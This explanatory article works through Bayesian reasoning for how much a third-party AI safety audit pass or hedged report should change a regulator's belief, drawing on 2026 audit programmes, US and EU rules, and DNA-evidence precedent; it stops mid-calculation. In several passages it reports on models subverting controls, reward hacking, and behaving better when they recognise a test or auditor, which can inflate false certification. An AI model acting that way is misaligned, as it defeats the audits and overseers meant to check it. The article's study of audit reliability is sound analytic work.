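# How much a third-party AI safety audit should change a regulator's mind when the auditor may be wrong

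## AI safety audits, and how a report changes a probability

An AI safety audit is an outside party's check of an AI developer's safety claims or practices against a stated standard. Most current interest is in audits of frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The auditor examines some mix of the company's models, records, software and staff, then writes a report. The regulator receives the report and must judge whether the developer meets a safety standard, usually knowing far less about the developer than the auditor does.

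An auditor can miss a fault that is there or report one that isn't. A regulator who adopts the auditor's conclusion outright will therefore be too confident, but the report is still evidence and shouldn't be ignored. The regulator could calculate exactly how far the report should change the probability of a fault if they knew how often the auditor makes each kind of error, but nobody knows those rates for AI audits.

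AI safety audits are usually compared to financial audits. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, Bruce Barcott likens AI auditors to the accounting firms that sign off a corporation's books, and recalls that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. The comparison is limited because accountants follow settled rules about what a proper audit contains, and no such standard exists yet for frontier AI, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American.

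### Who does the work, and what they produce

Nonprofits and small research companies do much of the auditing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and with the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four pilot assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

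These engagements differ in what they cover. Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or OpenAI's controls during training, testing and internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week plan to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and assess how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the measure that scores it). How much the teams may see is in dispute. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

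People in the field use "evaluation", "audit" and "attestation" loosely, but the differences matter to anyone acting on the result. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might make 500 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model and succeed 12 times. That result is a measurement, which nobody can pass or fail until someone sets a limit. Suppose the developer has promised in a published policy that fewer than 5% of attempts will succeed. An outsider who checks that promise, including whether the attempts were serious and whether customers get the same safeguards as the tester did, is performing an audit. If the outsider then signs a statement that the promise holds, that statement is an attestation. An audit may draw on many evaluations or none, since some standards concern paperwork, staffing or incident response.

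The shift from evaluation towards audit is a response to the limits of testing. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this falls short. Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and testing the final model can't reveal whether the company's monitors cover every deployment or how staff respond to alarms. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it.

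In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A pass is an audit report that finds the tested condition met, and a fail is one that finds it not met. METR's first conclusion is close to a pass, but its second is neither a pass nor a fail, because "plausible" is not a definite answer. Other auditors might attach an assurance level, a published grade for how much confidence a given kind of audit can support. A plain pass leaves out these complications, but it is the simplest case and the right one to learn on.

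Even honest and capable auditors will get things wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says in its explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise than purely internal review. It also says that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to is "notoriously difficult".

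### What the law requires in December 2026

No American law yet requires a frontier developer to have completed an outside audit. A voluntary agreement has deadlines coming soon, one state statute requires audits starting in 2028, and several other laws require only disclosure.

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers. First, the companies should run internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Second, an internal team should check those controls. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent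 committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Congress remains at an impasse over legislation. The signatories said it may make sense, over time, to turn the steps into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

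The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list of companies after absorbing it. The pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

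A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that its controls should meet, so the auditor could start work with nothing definite to audit against. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and because the accord creates no regulatory requirements, no regulator gains a right to read them. Because the accord says "auditor or evaluator", a company could also satisfy the third layer with model testing. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this claim plausible but holds that the pilot falls short of Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

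Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits every year. The Transparency Coalition adds that it also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the act as the first state law to require such audits and says they start in 2028. The rest of the act takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

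California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require audits. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they can comply by disclosing that none did. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as trusting companies to choose and disclose their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern and also leaves the hiring of an auditor to the developer. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers 2026), from 1 January 2027 developers with more than $500 million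 in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

California and Virginia are working on rules for who may call themselves an AI auditor. According to the Transparency Coalition, California lawmakers passed two measures in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 has the state keep a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, which could reach legislators as a bill in early 2027.

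The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 55, which sets out these duties, does not specify whether insiders or outsiders must do the testing. Signatories to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary text that providers can use to show compliance, undertake to have qualified independent external evaluators test such a model in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if an early search found no qualified evaluators, in which case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. This is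 evaluation more than audit, since nobody outside the company has to attest that it follows its own safety framework. Under Article 92 of the Act, the European Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

For the next year or so, then, most outside reports that reach an American regulator will be ones a developer chose to commission. Some will be model evaluations labeled as audits. The regulator still needs a way to weigh these reports.

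### Bayes' rule in odds form

Before reading a report, a regulator assigns some probability, called the prior, to a claim being true. Bayes' rule relates the prior to the posterior, which is the probability after taking the report into account. The rule is easiest to use with odds.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.80 means odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 to 1 give a probability of 4/(1 + 4) = 0.80.

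Suppose a town has 100 boilers, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty. Its inspector passes 90% of the sound boilers and 30% of the faulty ones, so 72 sound boilers and 6 faulty ones pass. The odds that a randomly chosen boiler is sound are 4 to 1. If the boiler has passed inspection, the odds are 72 to 6, or 12 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.92. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 3, which is the rate at which sound boilers pass (90%) divided by the rate at which faulty ones do (30%).

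That is the whole rule. In symbols, let H be the claim and R the report, and read P(R | H) as "the probability of R if H is true". Then

P(H | R) / P(not-H | R) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not-H)]

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it measures the weight of the report. The derivation takes two lines. By the definition of conditional probability, P(H | R) = P(R | H) P(H) / P(R), and likewise P(not-H | R) = P(R | not-H) P(not-H) / P(R). Divide the first by the second, and P(R), the overall probability of getting such a report, cancels.

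The true pass rate is the probability that the auditor reports a pass when the tested condition is met, which is 0.90 for the inspector. The false pass rate is the probability that the auditor reports a pass when the condition is not met, which is 0.30 for the inspector. For a claim about the tested condition itself, the likelihood ratio of a pass is the true pass rate divided by the false pass rate.

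A regulator needs both rates to know how much a pass should change the odds. The most common summary of an auditor's quality, the share of cases the auditor gets right, can be badly misleading. The inspector above is right about 86 boilers in 100, because 72 sound ones pass and 14 faulty ones fail. A lazy inspector who passes every boiler without looking is right about 80 in 100, which sounds nearly as good. But the lazy inspector passes sound and faulty boilers at the same rate, 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds.

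Lowering the false pass rate can usually increase the likelihood ratio of a pass more than raising the true pass rate can. If the first inspector learned never to fail a sound boiler, the true pass rate would rise from 0.90 to 1 and the likelihood ratio from 3 to about 3.3. Halving the false pass rate from 0.30 to 0.15 would double the ratio to 6. Since an auditor's true pass rate cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the false pass rate.

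A fail has its own likelihood ratio, which needn't be the reciprocal of the ratio for a pass. The first inspector fails 10% of sound boilers and 70% of faulty ones, so a fail multiplies the odds of soundness by 1/7. Odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 7, a probability of about 0.36. A fail from this inspector changes the odds much more than a pass, which multiplies them by 3.

Finally, the false pass rate is easy to confuse with the chance that a pass is false. The inspector passes 30% of faulty boilers, but only 6 of the 78 boilers that pass are faulty, about 8%. The second figure depends on how many boilers were faulty before the inspection. If the same inspector visits a neglected town where only 20 boilers in 100 are sound, 18 sound boilers will pass along with 24 faulty ones. Most passes there are wrong, although the inspector is just as accurate as before and a pass still multiplies the odds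 by 3. The likelihood ratio describes how the auditor performs on a given kind of test, and the prior has to come from somewhere else. Two regulators with different priors can therefore agree about the weight of a report and still end up with different posteriors.

### A developer, a safeguard and a pass

Unlike a boiler inspection, an AI audit seldom tests exactly what the regulator wants to know. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a developer meets a safety standard for keeping its AI agents within the systems they have permission to use. The standard covers monitoring, computer security, the authority of safety staff to halt a run, and incident handling. The auditor has tested only one safeguard, a monitor that should detect and stop an agent trying to leave its test environment, and reports that it passed.

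An audit involves three separate statements. H is "the developer meets the safety standard", E is "the tested safeguard works", and R is "the auditor reports a pass". The regulator wants to know whether H is true, but the auditor tests E, and the regulator receives only R. The numbers below are illustrative, and no one has measured them for any real auditor or developer.

| Quantity | Meaning | Illustrative value |
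|---|---|---|
| P(H) | Prior that the developer meets the standard | 0.60 |
| P(E given H) | Probability that the safeguard works if the developer meets the standard | 0.95 |
| P(E given not-H) | Probability that the safeguard works if the developer does not meet the standard | 0.30 |
| P(R given E) | True pass rate | 0.95 |
| P(R given not-E) | False pass rate | 0.40 |

Either H or E can be true when the other is false. A developer may have an excellent monitor and still miss the standard, because nobody on the night shift has the authority to act on its alarms, or because the monitor covers the test environment and not the rest of the company. That is why E still has a probability of 0.30 when H is false. Less often, a developer meets the standard although this safeguard doesn't work, say because the standard allows a second control to cover the same risk, so the probability of E when H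 is true is 0.95 and not 1.

In real engagements, E is narrower than H. The accord's external auditor will assess whether a company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. METR reviewed one section of one risk report, and Transluce will examine a single family of internal tests. Each auditor can be right about its E without addressing much of H.

Given the illustrative inputs, the regulator should put the probability that the safeguard works at 0.69 before the audit. This is the sum of the probability that the developer meets the standard and the safeguard works (0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57) and the probability that the developer doesn't meet the standard but the safeguard works anyway (0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12). The regulator therefore starts out somewhat more confident that the safeguard works than that the developer meets the standard.

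The illustrative false pass rate of 0.40 means that the auditor would pass four in ten safeguards that don't work. An auditor can make this mistake by trying too few attacks, trying the wrong ones, or testing a version of the system that differs from the one in use. The model under test can also contribute. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but the model's answers tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. If a model behaves better in front of an auditor, the audit is an easier test for a monitor meant to catch its bad behaviour. These reasons don't establish a rate of 0.40 rather than 0.20 or 0.60, and a regulator who has a better number should use it.

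The example assumes that the report depends on H only through E. Given whether the safeguard works, a pass is equally probable whether or not the developer meets the wider standard. In symbols, P(R | E, H) = P(R | E, not-H), and the same holds with not-E in place of E. The regulator can therefore describe the auditor with two rates instead of four. This assumption is a reasonable starting point, but it can fail. A developer that neglects the standard may also steer the auditor towards a tidied-up demonstration, or pay for the audit and look for a lenient firm. Broken safeguards would then pass more often at developers that fail the standard than at those that meet it, and a pass would be weaker evidence for H than the illustrative inputs imply.

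## Treating the auditor's report as definite

The regulator can calculate a posterior from the illustrative inputs after deciding what the report has made certain. In a hard-report model, the report is a plain pass or fail, and the regulator knows for certain which one the auditor reported. In the illustrative example, a pass raises the probability that the developer meets the standard from 0.60 to 0.83 if the regulator takes it as proof that the tested safeguard works, but only to 0.71 if the regulator allows for the chance that the auditor was wrong.

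### Taking a pass as proof

If a regulator treats a pass as proof of E, the auditor's reliability does not enter the calculation. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the safeguard works if the developer meets the standard, divided by the probability that it works if the developer does not. This is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Prior odds of 1.5 to 1 that the developer meets the standard become 4.75 to 1, which is the illustrative probability of 0.83. Treating a fail as proof that the safeguard is broken would lower the probability to about 0.10. Both results would be the same whether the auditor spent four months inside the company or one afternoon.

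There is still a decent case for treating the report as definite. A regulator has to either grant a licence or refuse it. Developers also want to know before an audit what will satisfy the regulator. They can plan around a rule that a pass from an approved auditor is enough, but not around an official's private opinion of each audit firm. On this view, regulators should deal with auditor error before any audit begins, by accrediting auditors and striking off the careless ones. European product law also gives companies a settled route to compliance, though through standards rather than audits. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis notes that companies that follow harmonised European standards can gain a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

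This is a good argument about how the law should treat a pass, but a weaker one about what the regulator should believe. An agency could accept every pass from an approved auditor as sufficient for a licence and still use the lower probability when deciding where to send its own inspectors.

Accreditation also has to exist before anyone can rely on it. California's registry and working groups are at an early stage, and progress in Europe has been slow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, acknowledges that standards and national conformity assessment frameworks arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The delay also left companies that wanted predictability without it.

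Even a good accreditation scheme could not hold an auditor's false pass rate constant, because the rate depends partly on the system being audited. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) models an audit of an AI system that fails 6% of the time in real use, which is above the permitted limit. The chance of wrongly certifying the system is 0.2% if it never recognises that it is being audited, 8.7% if it recognises this half the time, and 74.3% if it always does. The sample size is 400 in all three cases, so an accreditor who checked only the auditor's procedure would see no difference between them.

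### Allowing for the auditor's errors

Updating on R, the fact that the auditor reported a pass, is more careful than updating on E. The evidence scholar David Schum called this kind of reasoning cascaded inference, because one or more uncertain steps lie between the evidence and the final question. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (Schum, 2013) traces it to the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who was charting such chains of reasoning in 1913.

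*Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) gives the simplest example, a witness who testifies that the defendant was at the scene of the crime. A juror must first judge whether the defendant was there, given what the juror knows about the witness, and then judge how strongly being there suggests guilt. The testimony doesn't establish that the defendant was there, since the witness might have said the same if the defendant had been at home.

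In the audit, the chain runs from H to E to R. Whether the developer meets the standard affects whether the safeguard works, which in turn affects what the auditor reports. A pass can come about in two ways: the safeguard works and the auditor correctly passes it, or the safeguard is broken and the auditor passes it anyway. Adding the two gives the probability of a pass at a developer that meets the standard:

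P(R | H) = P(E | H) × P(R | E) + P(not-E | H) × P(R | not-E)

= 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9225

The same sum for a developer that does not meet the standard is

P(R | not-H) = P(E | not-H) × P(R | E) + P(not-E | not-H) × P(R | not-E)

= 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.565

Both lines rely on the earlier assumption that the report depends on H only through E. Dividing the first result by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 2.45, which gives an illustrative posterior of 0.71.

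It may be easier to see this by counting. Imagine 10,000 developers that match the illustrative inputs:

| Developer | Safeguard | Number | Auditor passes | Auditor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the standard | Works | 5,700 | 5,415 | 285 |
| Meets the standard | Broken | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Does not meet it | Works | 1,200 | 1,140 | 60 |
| Does not meet it | Broken | 2,800 | 1,120 | 1,680 |

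Of the 7,795 developers that pass, 5,535 (71%) meet the standard. The other 2,260 do not, and about half of those passed with a broken safeguard. A regulator who takes a pass as proof would wrongly treat all 2,260 as meeting the standard.

Of the 2,205 developers that fail, 465 meet the standard, so a fail lowers the illustrative probability from 0.60 to 0.21. A fail changes the probability much more than a pass does, because this auditor seldom fails a safeguard that works. But taking the fail as proof that the safeguard does not work would lower the probability further, to 0.10. Developers that meet the standard usually have working safeguards, so even a 5% error rate produces 285 mistaken fails among them, compared with 180 correct ones.

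The same method applies to a second auditor's report. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann 2005) gives the standard formula for several independent sources with known error rates. For the safeguard, the formula multiplies the odds of E by the true pass rate over the false pass rate for each pass, and by the corresponding ratio of fail rates for each fail. If two auditors with the illustrative rates both pass the safeguard, the probability that the developer meets the standard rises to 0.77. If one passes it and the other fails it, the reports don't cancel out, and the probability falls to 0.32.

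A regulator who applied the likelihood ratio of 1.6 twice would get 0.80 from two passes, which is too high. The first pass has already made it more probable that the safeguard works, so the second adds less. People often make this mistake. Schum and Martin asked 20 people to weigh invented trial evidence, and they gave a second witness who repeated the first about as much weight as the first. The double counting disappeared when the same people judged each step of the reasoning separately and the researchers combined their answers by formula. A second pass adds even less if the auditors share a blind spot, perhaps because they watched the same demonstration.

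### Two ceilings on the weight of a pass

The auditor's reliability and the choice of what to test both limit how much passing an audit can count for.

As with the boiler inspector, a pass can't multiply the odds of E by more than one divided by the false pass rate. For the illustrative auditor, that ceiling is 1/0.40 = 2.5, and a pass actually multiplies the odds by about 2.4. Even if this auditor never failed a working safeguard, a pass would raise the probability that the safeguard works from 0.69 to only 0.85.

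The same ceiling applies to H. P(R | H) and P(R | not-H) are both weighted averages of the true and false pass rates, so the first can't be higher than the true pass rate and the second can't be lower than the false pass rate. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, describes this limit with a "lie factor", which is 0 for a perfectly trustworthy reporter and 1 for a useless one. Evidence that would multiply the odds by a million if we saw it ourselves can multiply them by at most a thousand if it reaches us through a reporter with a lie factor of 1 in 1,000. Even that lie factor is very generous to human reporters in many practical cases, according to the essay.

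The other ceiling is that a pass can't count for more towards H than E itself would. To prove it, write *a* for P(E | H), *b* for P(E | not-H), *t* for the true pass rate and *f* for the false pass rate, and suppose that *a* is larger than *b*. The claim is that

[*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*] / [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*] ≤ *a*/*b*

Multiplying out gives *abt* + *bf* − *abf* on the left and *abt* + *af* − *abf* on the right. Cancelling leaves *bf* ≤ *af*, which is true because *b* is smaller than *a*. The two sides are equal only when *f* is zero. A pass from an auditor who never passes a broken safeguard therefore carries its full weight, even if they wrongly fail half of the working ones.

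In the illustrative example, then, a pass on this safeguard can justify a probability of at most 0.83. A regulator who wants to be 95% sure needs a likelihood ratio of nearly 13, and even a perfect test of this safeguard gives only 3.2. Past a certain point, money is better spent testing something else, such as whether night staff can act on the monitor's alarms, than on a more accurate auditor for the monitor.

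*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about scientific claims made with the help of generative AI. Once researchers have recorded their data, later processing can preserve the information the data contain about the world but can't add to it, unless new information comes in from another source. By the same reasoning, a consultant can't learn more about the developer than the audit report contains just by rereading it, but could do so by visiting the company.

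Side routes matter for audits too, because the ceiling set by E assumes that the report depends on H only through E. Schum and Martin found that the value of testimony is remarkably sensitive to small departures from this kind of assumption. An auditor who works inside a company for months may notice wider trouble and become harder to satisfy, in which case a pass could be stronger evidence for H than E itself. A pass can also count against the developer. Suppose that developers that miss the standard are so good at staging demonstrations that the auditor passes 95% of their broken safeguards, with the other illustrative inputs unchanged. A pass then lowers the probability that the developer meets the standard from 0.60 to 0.59, because developers that miss the standard pass slightly more often than those that meet it. This happens even though a pass still makes it slightly more probable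 that the safeguard works, and a working safeguard still favours the developer.

### The precedent of DNA evidence

Forensic scientists have already been through a version of this problem. When a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, the suspect may still be innocent for two reasons. Someone else may have left the sample and happen to share the suspect's profile, or the laboratory may have reported a match that isn't there. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, used Schum's method to combine the two. They assumed that the laboratory never misses a true match, which gives a likelihood ratio of

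1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

where RMP is the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person has the same profile, and FPP is the false positive probability, the chance that the laboratory reports a match between samples that don't match. The random match probability corresponds to P(E | not-H) in the audit example, and the false positive probability to the false pass rate.

"How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence" (2003) gives the example of a suspect whom police found only by searching a DNA database. The prior odds that the suspect left the sample are 1 to 1,000, and one person in a billion shares the DNA profile. If the laboratory never errs, a reported match raises the odds to a million to one. If it falsely reports a match in one of every 10,000 comparisons of samples that don't match, the odds after a reported match are only 10 to 1.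 At an error rate of one in 1,000 they are even, and at one in 100 they are 10 to 1 against. Most published estimates of this error rate at the time lay between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape, partly because of a false DNA match, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the attacker's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. Later tests cleared him, and he left prison in 1997.

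Courts nevertheless paid far more attention to coincidental matches than to error. Many refused to admit a DNA match without a sound estimate of the random match probability, but none had rejected one for lack of data on false positives. Thompson and colleagues blame this partly on people confusing the false positive rate with the chance that a reported match is false. A regulator could easily overlook error in the same way, by examining in detail what a test shows about a developer without asking how often the auditor is wrong.

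### When taking the report as proof is harmless

An error rate that greatly weakens one piece of evidence may hardly affect another. In the database case, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 cut the odds from a million to one to 10 to 1. But if one person in 1,000 shares the profile, the same error rate lowers the odds only from even to 0.91 to 1, because coincidental matches are already so common that a few laboratory errors make little difference.

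The equivalent rule for audits is that a regulator can safely take a pass as proof when false passes make up only a small share of the passes that deficient developers receive. For the illustrative auditor, about half of those passes are false. If its false pass rate were 0.05 instead of 0.40, allowing for error would give a probability of 0.81, close enough to 0.83 for most purposes. The case for accreditation is therefore sound for any auditor whose false pass rate really is that low. The shortcut also does no harm when both probabilities lead to the same action, as they do for a regulator who would investigate only if the probability fell below one half.

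*Coherently updating degrees of belief* (Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza, 2020) quotes the philosopher Colin Howson, who considers it a convenient approximation to treat evidence as certain when its probability has risen to almost 1. The illustrative pass raises the probability that the safeguard works only to 0.84, which is well short of that.

The shortcut is most dangerous with the most accurate tests. Taroni and colleagues give the example of a medical test that is positive for 95% of people with a disease and 1% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 95. If the laboratory also reports 4% of negative results as positive, the ratio falls to 19.2. With the illustrative auditor's error rates instead, it would be about 2.3. So even if the auditor switched to testing a safeguard that works at only 1% of deficient developers, the likelihood ratio of a pass would not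 be much higher than the present 1.6.

Even an assessment that allows for the auditor's error requires a plain pass or fail, which METR's review of Anthropic's risk report did not give. Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza, in *A probabilistic graphical model for assessing equivocal evidence*, draw on Schum to distinguish definite statements from uncertain ones. In cascaded inference, the person who receives a definite statement judges how credible its source is. When a witness reports being only 70% sure, the witness has already made part of that judgement, and the listener needs another rule, such as Jeffrey conditioning, which updates on a changed probability instead of a certainty. Schum and Martin point out that even "I don't know" can be very strong evidence when the witness seems to be holding something back, though it is worthless from an honest witness who doesn't know.

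The calculation also needs two error rates. Haenni and Hartmann note that such rates are well documented for many medical tests, but nobody has measured them for AI auditors. If a regulator guesses the rates, the answer will look exact but be no better than the guess.

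## Treating the auditor's report as uncertain

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion in May, but added that it "would likely disagree" if it had only the evidence Anthropic presented. METR was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

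METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains what was wrong with the evidence, which came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Five employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic went back to them and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but METR saw only summaries of those conversations, and one of the five had never directly answered the question.

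METR also graded Anthropic's claims one by one. It agreed that the model could not fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But METR was "uncertain" whether the first fact was enough to make the risk low.

METR hedges its other reviews in similar ways. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) accepts that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was low, but says that one disagreement "slightly reduced our confidence". METR could interview only one employee and couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. METR (March 2026) called the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk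 Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) warn that their review for METR is "relatively lightweight" and rests solely on Anthropic's internal report.

Reports like these are soft testimony, meaning the report itself is uncertain. Forensic writers also call it equivocal. To calculate with soft testimony, a regulator needs a number, and auditors seldom give one in a usable form. METR came closer in November, when it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. But that range is for a speed, and a regulator needs the probability that a condition is met.

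Suppose the auditor in the illustrative example writes that they are "80% confident" the safeguard works, instead of passing it. The regulator can use that number in two defensible ways, which give different answers.

### Jeffrey conditioning

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that changes the probability of a statement without making it certain. Taroni and colleagues quote his example of someone inspecting a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, the person gives a probability of 0.30 to green, 0.30 to blue and 0.40 to violet. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The person has learned something but can't state it in a sentence that is certainly true, so there is nothing to enter into Bayes' rule in its usual form.

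To derive Jeffrey's rule, write P0 for the regulator's probabilities before the report and P1 for those after it. The safeguard either works or doesn't, so it is always true that

P1(H) = P1(H | E) × P1(E) + P1(H | not-E) × P1(not-E)

Now assume that the report has changed the probability of E and has told the regulator nothing else. How strongly a working safeguard suggests that the developer meets the standard is then the same as before, so P1(H | E) = P0(H | E), and likewise for not-E. Substituting these gives Jeffrey conditioning:

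P1(H) = P0(H | E) × P1(E) + P0(H | not-E) × P1(not-E)

The regulator calculates the posterior twice, once assuming the safeguard works and once assuming it doesn't, then averages the two results, weighting each by the new probability of its assumption. In the illustrative example, the two posteriors are 0.83 and 0.10. If the regulator now gives the safeguard a 0.80 probability of working, the probability that the developer meets the standard is 0.80 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.68.

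Before the report, 6,900 of the 10,000 imagined developers had working safeguards. Of these, 5,700 met the standard and 1,200 didn't. Under the rule, the regulator raises the total to 8,000 by scaling up both groups in the same proportion, to 6,609 and 1,391. The regulator scales down the number of developers with broken safeguards from 3,100 to 2,000 in the same way, which leaves 194 that meet the standard and 1,806 that don't. Altogether, 6,803 developers now meet the standard, or 68%. Taroni and colleagues call this proportional scaling the principle of symmetry. If the report has changed only the probability of E, the regulator has no reason to favour one group of developers with working safeguards over another.

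When P1(E) is 1, the second term vanishes and the rule gives the same answer as taking a pass for proof.

The assumption that P(H | E) stays fixed is often called rigidity, and an audit can easily violate it. An auditor might be 80% confident that the monitor works but mention that staff routinely ignore its alarms. A working monitor is then weaker evidence about the developer, and the old figure of 0.83 is too high. METR did something like this in its May review. It accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, but pointed out that a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. That objection lowers P(H | E) without changing the probability of E. A regulator who applied Jeffrey's rule to METR's "agree" on the narrow claim, and kept the old P(H | E), would have missed the most important criticism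 in the review.

### Reading the same words as a likelihood ratio

Taroni and colleagues list the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence among the alternatives to Jeffrey's approach. It treats the auditor's report as an observation that is some number of times more probable if E is true than if E is false. The regulator needs only that ratio, and multiplies their own odds of E by it.

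On this reading, "80% confident" means 0.80 to 0.20, a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of the safeguard working. The illustrative odds that it works rise from about 2.2 to 8.9, a probability of 0.90. To carry this through to the developer, the regulator uses the same chain as for a plain pass, with 4 and 1 in place of the true and false pass rates:

(0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1) / (0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 1) = 3.85/1.90, or about 2.0
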